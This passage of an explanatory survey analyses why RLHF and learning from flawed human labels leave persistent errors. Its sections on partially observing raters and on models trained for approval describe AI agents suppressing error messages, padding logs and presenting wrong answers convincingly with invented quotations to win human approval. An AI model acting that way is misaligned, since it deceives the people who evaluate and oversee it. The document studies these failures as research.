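The average reward determines the direction of training's effect only when the penalty is strong. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 1, while a tenth of agreeing answers have a reward of 3 and the rest have 0. Agreeing answers then have the lower average reward, 0.3. At β = 2, training reduces the odds of agreement by about 18%. At β = 0.5, it multiplies them by 5.6, because the policy concentrates on the few agreeing answers with very high rewards. A developer who tests a policy after light training can therefore see the bias towards agreement shrink, even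 though heavier training on the same rewards would increase it.

### Raters with different criteria

A bonus can arise when the data combine choices from people who want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Its hypothetical example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of these users prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grants. This helps most users slightly and harms a minority badly.

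Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if people compare every pair equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. For each answer, the number of wins that the model predicts must equal the number that occurred:

sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of P(a beats b).

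The left side is larger for answers with higher rewards, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by win rate. The published proof adds a small penalty on large rewards to ensure that a best fit always exists, and the penalty does not change this order.

Borda count can choose the wrong answer even when a majority is right about every pair. In this example, two groups of raters each choose whichever answer has the higher utility for them:

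| Answer | Utility for 60% of raters | Utility for 40% of raters | Average utility | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 60% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 20% |

A has the highest average utility and beats both B and C by 60% to 40%. But B beats C every time, which gives it the best overall record, so the reward model ranks B first. A policy that always gives the reward model's top answer loses 0.22 of average utility. Without C in the comparisons, A would have ranked first. Voting theorists have long known this defect of Borda count, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists it among the properties that RLHF inherits.

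Replacing Borda count with a better voting rule would not fully solve the problem. If the smaller group's utilities were ten times larger, B would have the highest average utility (1.1, against 0.6 for A). Every rater would still make the same choices, so no method that uses only the comparisons can be right in both cases. This is the two-point argument again, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general result of this kind.

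Random error by individual raters can ease this problem because it reveals how strongly they feel. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make fewer mistakes when the difference in value between two answers is large. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) finds that this information allows better guarantees than voting rules can give without it. But it is not enough to estimate each group's utilities separately, because each user may supply only one comparison, with no group label.

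Hidden context is sometimes harmless. The reward model ranks answers by average utility if raters' deviations from each answer's average are independent and identically distributed across answers, and a mild further condition holds. In the Pell Grant example the distributions are not identical, because users differ far more in how much they value that information than they do for most other content.

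Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied a public Anthropic dataset whose developers had mixed two criteria on purpose. Raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each part and a third on both. They counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which people design to get around a chatbot's safety training.

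| Training comparisons | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model loses about 44% of the harmlessness model's safety advantage over the helpfulness model. The fit trades helpfulness against harmlessness according to how often each wins, whereas a developer might want a rule such as "be helpful unless the request is harmful".

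### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters with identical aims can still reward the wrong thing if they do not see everything the AI did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses raters who see only a record of events, such as a log file, and judge by what they believe happened. With unlimited comparisons, and if events fully determine what the raters see, RLHF favours the policy with the highest *believed* value.

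In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and can suppress error messages. The following numbers are illustrative. A successful installation is worth 2, a failure with a visible error −1, a failure with a hidden error −1.5, and not trying 0. Half of all attempts succeed. When the log contains no message, raters think there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it did not try, so they value such a log at −0.3.

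| Policy | True value | Value that raters believe |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Do not install | 0 | −0.30 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, which lowers true value by 0.25. If raters' suspicion of a silent log rose above two thirds, RLHF would select the policy that shows errors instead. Lang and colleagues calculated the threshold for their own version and found that the trained agent switched policies exactly there.

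Raters who are too suspicious can also make the agent worse. In a second example, a successful installation shows no message by default, but the agent can turn on detailed logging, which users dislike. If raters tend to assume that no message means the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to produce long logs to prove it did the work.

Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, and they prove that any truly suboptimal policy that RLHF selects must show at least one of them, as long as RLHF would have rejected the truly best policy. The proof rests on an accounting identity:

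believed value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

Raters value the selected policy more highly than the truly best policy, but its true value is lower. They must therefore overestimate the selected policy more than the best one, or underestimate it less. Like the floor theorem, this result assumes that the two objectives have different best policies. Lang and colleagues also give cases in which raters misjudge the selected policy but it is still the best one, which again shows that not every bias leads to a worse policy.

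Knowing exactly what raters see and believe sometimes helps. The comparisons then determine the true values up to a constant and an "ambiguity", meaning any change in values that averages to zero under every belief raters might hold. In the first installation example, a successful run looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the comparisons reveal only the average value of those two outcomes. The second example has no ambiguity. When Lang and colleagues built the raters' beliefs into training, the agent learned the best policy in three of four test settings, whereas ordinary RLHF had failed in all four. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory had predicted remaining ambiguity there.

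### Raters who misjudge the agent

A rater who can see everything can still go wrong by misjudging what the AI is able to do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car with two routes, a short one along the edge of a cliff and a longer, safe one. The short route is better for a car that drives perfectly. A rater who assumes perfect driving will prefer it, and a car that learns to take it may go over the edge.

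Dandekar and colleagues give an upper bound on how much a trained policy loses if it exactly follows the preferences of a rater who makes errors. If the rater misjudges the long-run value of one action in one situation by δ, the loss is at most δ/(1 − d), where d is the discount factor, which sets how much less each later step counts. With δ = 0.1 and d = 0.9, the bound is 1. They extend it to several errors by using the largest δ, but the extended bound seems too small by a factor of two, because a rater who overrates one action by δ and underrates another by δ in the same situation can reverse a true difference of almost 2δ. Both versions only limit how large the loss can be, so neither establishes a floor.

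They also ran a simulation in which an agent crosses a grid with cliffs and sometimes moves at random. Simulated raters judged routes on the assumption of a certain rate of random moves, which could be wrong. The table gives the trained agent's average score:

| Rate that raters assume | Actual rate 0 | Actual rate 0.1 | Actual rate 0.3 | Actual rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
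| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Correct beliefs gave the best score in three of the four columns, though their benefit was small at a rate of 0.3. For an agent with a rate of 0.1, raters who assumed perfect control did better than raters who knew the truth. Wrong beliefs usually hurt here, but less consistently than the theory might suggest.

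People's choices respond to such beliefs. Before asking participants to compare clips of a self-driving car, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of the car driving well, another a video of it crashing, and a third no video. The group that saw the crash chose the cautious clip more often than the group that saw good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third. The analysis covered 46 people per group and used only answers that participants gave with very high confidence.

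### Do more comparisons close the gap?

These biases remain even with unlimited data. The main theorem in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) describes a gap that disappears, although the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*, suggests one that persists.

The set-up has two possible worlds, + and −, which differ only on a "hard" share α of inputs. Let G be the value that a policy loses by doing what is best in the wrong world. Gaikwad proves that, whatever the learner does with n comparisons, its expected loss in one of the worlds is at least

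(G/4) · e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · atanh(2ε).

Here ε measures how far the labels on hard inputs depart from an even split, and atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.17G for 100 comparisons, 0.004G for 1,000 and practically zero for 10,000. The bound limits how fast a learner can tell the worlds apart, so it is not a floor.

The description of the labels raises a more basic problem. On hard inputs, according to the paper, a label favours the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in world + and ½ − ε in world −. The paper's proposed simulation also reverses which action is better on those inputs. Take an input where action 1 is better in world + and action 0 in world −, with ε = 0.1:

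| World | Truly better action | Probability that the label favours it | Probability that the label favours action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| − | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so the set-up, read literally, gives the learner no information about which world it is in, and the correct exponent is zero. By the two-point argument, every learner then loses at least G/2 in one of the worlds, however many comparisons it has. This would be a permanent floor, which is stronger than the published result.

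It would also defeat Gaikwad's remedy, a "calibration oracle" that identifies the hard inputs so the learner can collect comparisons there and take a majority vote. The vote would favour action 1 in both worlds.

The published formula is right if ½ + ε and ½ − ε are instead the probabilities that a label favours action 1 in the two worlds. The labels then differ between the worlds, and the majority vote works. But most labels on hard inputs are also correct in both worlds, so the feedback is noisy but not misleading. Neither reading matches the paper's description of misleading feedback that a learner can overcome by knowing where it occurs.

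### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A developer who finds a bias in a reward model may try to subtract it. For example, reward models often favour long answers, so developers add a length penalty. Such a correction can backfire, as in the earlier grading example, where correcting for the graders' leniency made grades less accurate because the leniency had been offsetting a form that rounded grades down. Optimisation adds another risk, because the policy can change in some other way in response to the corrected reward.

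Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained a small open language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against an existing reward model and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. They used three values of λ, with four training runs for each:

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Largest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
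| Average confidence that the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the shift.

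A likely mechanism is that caveats make answers longer, which increases the length penalty. Suppose the reward model gives the same score to a hedged answer of 200 tokens and a confident one of 150. With λ = 4, the penalty is 8 points for the hedged answer and 6 for the confident one, so the confident answer ends up 2 points ahead. But the experiment does not establish that overconfidence caused the drop in accuracy, because shorter answers may also leave the model less room to work out the answer.

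The usual tests can miss such a change because developers run them on a fixed set of answers, not on answers from the newly trained policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the score uses the true rewards. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data but different reference policies, and the outcomes range from success to harm.

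They also prove that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by comparing the policy's answers before and after the correction. This result is close to a definition, because it classifies outcomes by the change in true reward and in a list of irrelevant features, and assumes the developer can measure both. The developer would miss a shift towards a feature that is not on the list.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution. They also retested a published method for removing length bias on five reward models. Across a whole set of test answers, the method cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, the ones that compete during training, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and in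 three of those four the correlation was stronger than the original.

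## What do experiments show about the size of the floor?

No experiment can measure the floor directly, because it is the excess error that would remain with unlimited labels. Researchers can instead train two copies of a model on the same inputs, one with human labels and the other with verified answers, and measure the gap in their true error as the number of labels grows. If the gap levels off above zero instead of closing, it is a floor rather than an effect of limited data.

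The answers used for testing must be verified too. In the running example, the filter that passes forgeries contradicts 22% of human labels and the perfect filter contradicts 26%, so a test scored against human labels would rank the worse filter first. The copy trained on verified answers controls for approximation error. For example, the class with only two filters had a true error of 30% but no floor, because verified labels would not have changed that error.

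One training size is not enough to measure a floor, because wrong labels slow learning even where they cause no floor. If people mislabel 40% of a group of emails, a majority vote is wrong 32% of the time with five labels but only about 2% of the time with 101. An experimenter who stopped at five would see a large gap although the floor is zero. A small sample can also understate the floor. With 25 labels per group, the filter in the running example had a true error of 17.4%, below its floor of 20%.

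### Tests of the floor theorem

Rodriguez Dominguez offers four sets of experiments as support for the floor theorem. Each compares a score learned from human judgements with a mixture of that score and an added signal. The weight α is the human score's share of the mixture, so α = 1 means the human score alone.

The first set uses a public collection of human comparisons of chatbot answers. The added signal is the probability that TinyLlama, a small language model, assigns to each answer. The table gives the share of held-out comparisons that each version ranked as the human rater did, with the human-only figure first and the equal mixture second.

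| Training pairs | BERT-tiny | DistilRoBERTa | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.373 / 0.411 | 0.355 / 0.395 | 0.349 / 0.384 |
| 4,000 | 0.410 / 0.409 | 0.406 / 0.409 | 0.397 / 0.409 |
| 8,000 | 0.429 / 0.427 | 0.446 / 0.430 | 0.444 / 0.428 |
| 16,000 | 0.437 / 0.461 | 0.441 / 0.447 | 0.457 / 0.465 |

These figures measure agreement with human raters, so they cannot reveal a floor in true risk. They also show no plateau, since human-only accuracy is higher at 16,000 pairs than at 2,000 for all three models. The paper concludes that the mixture matches or exceeds human-only training across scales, but human-only training scores higher in four of the 12 comparisons, including all three at 8,000 pairs.

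A more basic problem is that every figure in the table is below 0.5, the score expected from a coin flip. Reversing each model's choices would improve its score, which suggests a fault in the set-up. Swapped labels alone would not explain this. In a separate test, Rodriguez Dominguez flipped 40% of the training labels at random, which should pull anything learned from the labels towards 0.5, but BERT-tiny's accuracy fell from 0.399 to 0.389. The below-chance scores also make the gains from mixing hard to interpret. Adding an unrelated signal to such a score tends to bring it closer to 0.5, so the mixture can improve without any new information about the answers.

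The synthetic experiment has a known target. As the human share rises from 0 to 1, a measure of distance from the true reward grows from 0.632 to 4.965, but accuracy in ranking pairs stays between 0.493 and 0.513. Even with no human share, accuracy is 0.510, about the same as a coin flip, so the experiment has no successful learner to compare with the human-only version.

### When the added signal is the answer

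The third experiment uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each pair contains a correct and an incorrect solution, and the added signal is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy rises from 0.696 with the human score alone to 0.868, 0.983 and 1.000 as α falls to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

This result follows from the formula. The mixture ranks a pair correctly whenever the human score prefers the wrong solution by less than (1 − α)/α, which is ⅓ at α = 0.75 and 1 at α = 0.5. The figures therefore show only how often and how strongly the human score errs. It prefers the wrong solution in 30.4% of pairs, by more than ⅓ in 13.2%, and by more than 1 in 1.7%. At α = 0, the procedure looks up the answer. The 30.4% was measured against verified answers, but without results for the same model trained on verified labels, or for a second training size, it could be floor,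 approximation error or estimation error.

On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the added signal again identifies the correct program perfectly and scores 1.000 on its own. But an equal mix of that signal and the human score gives 0.481, the same as the human score alone. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes this to normalisation, which subtracts the mean from each signal and divides by its standard deviation.

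Normalising within each pair could produce this effect. The higher of two different numbers becomes +1 and the lower becomes −1, however far apart they were, so the correct program wins when the two signals agree and both programs end up at zero when they disagree. The mixture therefore never ranks the wrong program higher, but it ranks the right one higher only as often as the human score does, 48.1% of the time. Normalising over a large batch would not have this effect, because the correct program would lead by two standard deviations on the added signal. If the human scores were roughly normal, the mixture would then be right about nine times in ten.

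The accuracy then depends on how the code handles ties. The paper also replaced the added signal with random Gaussian noise and reports that this matched human-only performance, which provides a check:

| Treatment of ties | Mixture with the perfect signal | Mixture with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 0.481 | 0.24 |
| Count as half right | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Follow the human score | 0.481 | 0.481 |
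| Reported | 0.481 | about 0.481 |

Breaking ties by following the human score would explain both the main result and the control, whereas counting ties as errors explains only the main result. Code could follow the human score by accident, for example if it added a tiny constant to each standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero and the human scores were further apart than the others. This is a guess, because the paper does not say how it treats ties.

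0.481 is within the reported margin (0.019) of a coin flip, and it stays the same when up to 40% of the human labels are flipped. The human score came from a model of style, which apparently contains no information about whether code works. None of the four sets of experiments shows a floor or a finite-data gap.

### Human labels for small photographs

CIFAR-10N comes much closer to a proper measurement. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to sort 50,000 photographs into ten classes such as cat, deer and truck. Three workers labelled each photograph, which already had a label that researchers treat as correct.

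A single worker's labels are wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote among the three is wrong 9.03% of the time. Wei and colleagues built the "worst" set, which is wrong 40.21% of the time, by picking a wrong label whenever at least one of the three was wrong, so it does not represent any real annotator. If each worker errs on a photograph with probability p, the worst label is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − p)³, which is already above one half when p is 21%. The worst set can therefore mislead a model about photographs that most people label correctly.

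Mistakes cluster on certain photographs. If every photograph were equally hard and workers erred independently, a majority vote would be wrong at most 8.3% of the time. According to the published shares, all three workers agreed on 60.27% of the photographs and were all correct on 59.79%, which implies that they all gave the same wrong label to about 0.5%.

Zhu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these labels without correcting for errors. They converted each photograph into a list of features with DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and fitted a logistic regression to the features. They did the same with correct labels and with labels that they had flipped evenly at random:

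| Training labels | Share wrong | Accuracy on correct test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 99.25% |
| Majority of three workers | 9% | 98.69% |
| One worker (three sets) | 17–18% | 98.65–98.80% |
| Random flips | 20% | 99.23% |
| Worst of three workers | 40% | 95.71% |
| Random flips | 40% | 99.10% |

Every row uses the same inputs, features and learning method. The gap from correct labels is about half a percentage point for ordinary human labels and 3.5 points for the worst set.

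The experiment used only one training size, so it can't show a plateau, but the random flips help separate a floor from a finite-data effect. Random flips spread errors evenly, which causes no floor for the 0–1 loss in an unrestricted class, so any accuracy lost to them is mostly a finite-data effect. With 40% of labels wrong, random flips lower accuracy by 0.15 points and human errors lower it by 3.54. Most of the 3.54-point loss therefore depends on where the human errors fall. More data could still recover some of it, on photographs where the correct label is only slightly more common than the next.

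Majority voting halves the share of wrong labels without improving the classifier's accuracy. The theory predicts this if voting mainly removes scattered errors, which the classifier can already average out, and leaves the errors that annotators share.

The training loss accounts for part of the gap. When mean absolute error replaces the logistic loss, the single-worker sets reach 99.01–99.11%, compared with 99.27% for correct labels, so the gap shrinks to about 0.2 points. A sigmoid loss raises the worst set to 96.66%, leaving a gap of 2.6 points. These figures suggest a floor of at most a few tenths of a point for ordinary labels on this task, and two or three points for the worst set.

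### Where the estimate of 4% comes from

Zhu and colleagues conjectured that the worst labels favour the wrong class on at most 4% of photographs. They based this on two classifiers, one trained on the correct labels and the other on the worst labels. The figure is in effect an estimate of how often the two classifiers choose different classes.

The estimate of about 4% adds little to the accuracy figures. One classifier is wrong on 0.75% of the test photographs and the other on 4.29%, so they must disagree on between 3.54% and 5.04% of them, and an estimate of about 4% was almost guaranteed. The estimate also attributes to misleading labels any mistake the second classifier makes for lack of data.

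The gap depends heavily on what training can adjust. With a smaller version of DINOv2, fitting only the final classifier gives 96.09% accuracy with correct labels and 91.14% with the worst label set. Training the whole network raises the first figure to 98.23% but lowers the second to 67.42%. A network that flexible can memorise individual wrong labels, much like the rule that copies the nearest training example, so the 31-point gap reflects the learning method more than the floor.

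CIFAR-100N, a harder version of the task, has 100 classes and one worker per photograph, and 40.20% of its labels are wrong. The classifier with the full DINOv2 features scores 92.85% when trained on correct labels and 83.17% when trained on human ones. Some of this gap is probably a floor. Wei and colleagues found that the most common label for pine trees, shrews and streetcars was a wrong one, so a model that could not tell one shrew from another would learn the wrong label for all of them. But some of the gap may have other causes, because there are only 500 training photographs per class, and some photographs show more than one class, so the "correct" label is not always the only valid one.

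### Human guesses and recorded facts

Comparable experiments with language are rarer and smaller. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) studied a task that people do badly, which is telling which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the correct answers did not depend on the annotators' guesses. Five annotators were right 60% of the time on a test sample, while a language model that learned from correct labels reached about 80%. The same model did much worse when its prompt contained human-labelled examples.

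The cause of this gap between human and verified labels is unclear, because a gap this large could arise without a floor. The prompt held only 48 human-labelled pairs, and just 53.8% of their labels were right. If those errors were random, a majority vote on a single question would need over 900 labels to be right with 99% probability.

Their similar result on Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot answers, does not show a floor in true risk. A model trained on human preferences scored 65.5%, and one trained on labels it had generated itself scored 68.0%. Both figures measure agreement with people, because the test answers were majority votes of four people.

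In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues compared the self-generated labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. The random errors did more damage than the self-generated ones, whereas on the photographs the human errors did more damage than random ones. In both cases, the share of wrong labels predicts the outcome poorly.

More human labels also still helped in the reward-model tests. Claude 4 Sonnet trained on 512 human-labelled comparisons scored roughly 0.73 to 0.75 on a standard benchmark, an estimate based on the reported lead of the self-labelled version. With 5,000 comparisons it scored above 0.79, so 512 were too few to reach any floor that may exist.

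A similar comparison would be possible in medicine. Suppose a hospital wants to predict from knee X-rays how much pain patients will report, but trains its model on radiologists' severity grades. If the X-rays contain signs of pain that the grades leave out, the model's error in predicting reported pain could have a floor. To measure it, the hospital could train a second copy on the patients' own reports and compare the two copies' errors in predicting pain as the number of training X-rays grows.

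### Training for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied two tasks where the reward comes from human judgement and the answers can be checked. The model had to answer a question about a long passage and argue for its answer, or write a program. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The table shows how their judgements changed after RLHF.

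| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. People accepted more wrong answers because the model had learned to present them more convincingly, for instance with invented quotations or more consistent arguments.

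Wen and colleagues also ran the comparison needed to measure the floor. They trained the same starting models in the same way, but with verified correctness as the reward, and correctness improved. The models could therefore have learned to do better, and the original reward limited them. This is good evidence of a gap, but it does not establish a plateau, because each reward model was trained on only one amount of data (8,525 judgements or 38,716 comparisons), and a better-trained one might have caught more errors.

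The programming reward imitated the judgement of human evaluators, who mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's ratings and another's. More comparisons could not improve this reward, because its definition is fixed.

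Even so, it does not necessarily cause a floor. A fully correct program passes the two easy tests and receives the maximum reward. If the model could solve every problem, the truly best policy would also be among the best by the reward, so the two sets of best policies would overlap and γ would be zero, as in the vault scenario with perfect labels. The sets can separate because a 7-billion-parameter model cannot solve every problem and may earn more reward by aiming for the easy tests than by attempting complete solutions. The experiment shows that training went wrong, but not which of these explanations applies.

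### Strong models trained on a weak model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labeller with a weaker model, which made it easy to vary label quality. They trained a small model on correct answers, used its predictions to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to find the best performance it could reach.

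The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family and measured the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the gap between the weak model's score and the ceiling that the larger model closes. If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the larger model scores 75%, the PGR is 50%, and the excess error is the 15 points by which the larger model falls below the ceiling.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
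|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest models |
| Chess puzzles | from near zero to above 40% |
| Predicting preferences between ChatGPT answers | usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

The larger models nearly always beat their labels but fell short of the ceiling. In the preference task, the "correct" answers were themselves human preferences, so that row does not measure errors in human labels.

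Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data the larger model would imitate its labeller perfectly and the PGR would fall to zero. The floor would then be the whole distance between the weak model and the ceiling, which is larger than any gap they measured. This assumes the larger model can represent all the weak model's mistakes. If it cannot, the projection inequality can guarantee a lasting gain.

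The training curves partly support their expectation. When the weak and strong models were far apart, true accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language questions, stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end, but finding that point requires correct answers. The filter in the running example follows the same pattern.

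But larger models copied the weak model's mistakes less often than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Full imitation might therefore need far more data than these experiments used, or never happen. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper with its own experiments, also attributes the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and advises against training for too long on weak labels.

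These results may overstate how well models would do when trained on human labels. Burns and colleagues point out that language models learn from human text, so human mistakes may be easier for them to predict than a small model's mistakes. They also note that the pretraining data probably contained questions like those in their tests, which would make the right answers easier to recover.

In a further experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on weak labels, then used correct answers to fit a linear classifier to the models' internal activations. On a selection of the language tasks, this classifier averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on the original models and 82% for full training on correct answers. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the models' internal activations, even though their outputs still copied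 some of the labeller's mistakes.

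## What lowers or removes the floor?

A developer can lower or remove the floor by changing how training uses people's labels, changing how people produce them, or getting information about the true answers from another source. In the running example, accurate error rates for bank notices could be enough to remove the floor of 0.20, but collecting more opinions about each notice and following the majority would not remove it.

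### Correcting the loss for known error rates

If the developer knows how often people make each kind of mistake, training can compensate. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) replace the loss ℓ with a corrected loss ℓ̃ that equals ℓ on average over people's mistakes. Suppose that people mislabel positives at a rate ρ₁ and negatives at a rate ρ₀, whatever the input. For any prediction f, the corrected loss has to satisfy one equation for each true class:

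(1 − ρ₁) ℓ̃(f, +) + ρ₁ ℓ̃(f, −) = ℓ(f, +)

ρ₀ ℓ̃(f, +) + (1 − ρ₀) ℓ̃(f, −) = ℓ(f, −)

Solving them gives

ℓ̃(f, +) = [(1 − ρ₀) ℓ(f, +) − ρ₁ ℓ(f, −)] / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

ℓ̃(f, −) = [(1 − ρ₁) ℓ(f, −) − ρ₀ ℓ(f, +)] / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

For annotators who miss 40% of positives and wrongly flag 10% of negatives, the corrected 0–1 loss is:

| Prediction | Loss if the label is positive | Loss if the label is negative | Average for a true positive | Average for a true negative |
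|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0 | 0.1 × (−0.8) + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1 |
| negative | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × (−0.2) = 1 | 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = 0 |

Averaged over the annotators' errors, the corrected loss equals the ordinary 0–1 loss on the true label. At an input where the true label is positive with probability η = 0.7, only 45% of these annotators' labels are positive, so ordinary training gives the wrong answer, "negative". The average corrected loss there is 0.30 for "positive" and 0.70 for "negative", so corrected training gives the right answer, "positive".

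With this correction, every predictor's average loss on noisy labels equals its average loss on correct labels. The correction therefore removes the floor caused by these errors in every model class, even with a surrogate loss. Any floor that the surrogate would cause with correct labels remains, as happens with the link-counting filter. The corrected logistic loss is still convex, but the corrected hinge loss generally is not, which makes it harder to minimise.

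Natarajan and colleagues also give a simpler method, which keeps the original loss and weights mistakes by the label. For the annotators above, a mistake on a positive label gets a weight of 0.65 and one on a negative label gets 0.35. Under the 0–1 loss, this has the same effect as lowering the threshold for η̃ to 0.35. If the error rates are unknown, they suggest tuning the weight on a validation set. The labels in that set need to be correct, because tuning on labels with the same unequal errors would favour the predictor that best fits them.

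### More classes, and the cost in data

Van Rooyen and Williamson (2018) extend the correction to any number of classes in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*. Each column of their matrix T gives the probability of each label for one true class. If T has an inverse, multiplying the list of losses by the transpose of that inverse gives the corrected loss. The labels need not match the classes one to one, so annotators may also answer "don't know". The method fails only if one class's column is a weighted sum of the others. With two classes and two labels, this happens when ρ₀ + ρ₁ = 1.

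In the earlier three-class example, people labelled a fifth of the first class as the second, which changed the probabilities from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to 0.32, 0.43 and 0.25. Inverting the matrix gives 0.32/0.8 = 0.40 for the first class and 0.43 − 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.35 for the second, so the first class is again the most probable.

The correction makes training more sensitive to chance, because it divides by a number that may be small. For symmetric noise and the 0–1 loss, the bounds of van Rooyen and Williamson imply the following:

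| Wrong labels | Largest corrected loss | Increase in labels needed for the same guarantee | Increase implied by their lower bound for any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 40% | 3 | 9 times | 5 times |
| 45% | 5.5 | 30 times | 10 times |

### When the error rates are unknown

Approximate error rates can still help. Suppose η is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and annotators again miss 40% of positives and wrongly flag 10% of negatives. Without a correction, the floor is 0.09. A developer who knows the miss rate but wrongly assumes no false alarms sets the threshold for η̃ at 0.30 instead of the correct 0.35, which lowers the floor to 0.01.

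The labels alone are rarely enough to work out their error rates. In *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, Bakshi and Maity (2023) study errors that depend only on the true class, and assume the developer knows how common each class is. They prove that even then, the labels determine the Bayes classifier only if there are two equally common classes. In that case, the correct threshold for η̃ is the overall share of positive labels, which the developer can calculate.

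Suppose instead that 20% of cases are positive and 26% of labels are. Two explanations are:

| Missed positives | False alarms | η where 40% of labels are positive | Best answer there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.375 | negative |
| 50% | 20% | 0.67 | positive |

If the share of positive labels is between 20% and 50% at every input, both explanations fit the labels equally well, however many are collected. The developer could tell them apart with an anchor point, such as an input known to be positive.

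Error rates that vary between inputs are harder to correct for, and van Rooyen and Williamson do not cover them. Each input then has its own η, ρ₀ and ρ₁, but single labels reveal only η̃. Using average rates does not solve this. In the running example, people miss 24% of all spam and wrongly flag 30% of genuine email, so the corrected threshold is 0.53. Only 40% of the labels on forged notices are "spam", which is below that threshold, so the filter still lets them through and the floor is still 0.20.

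### More labels for each input

Asking more people about each email removes the mistakes they make independently and entrenches the ones they share. Suppose 25 people label each email and training uses the majority answer:

| | One label | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that contradict the filter that passes forgeries | 22% | 3.6% |
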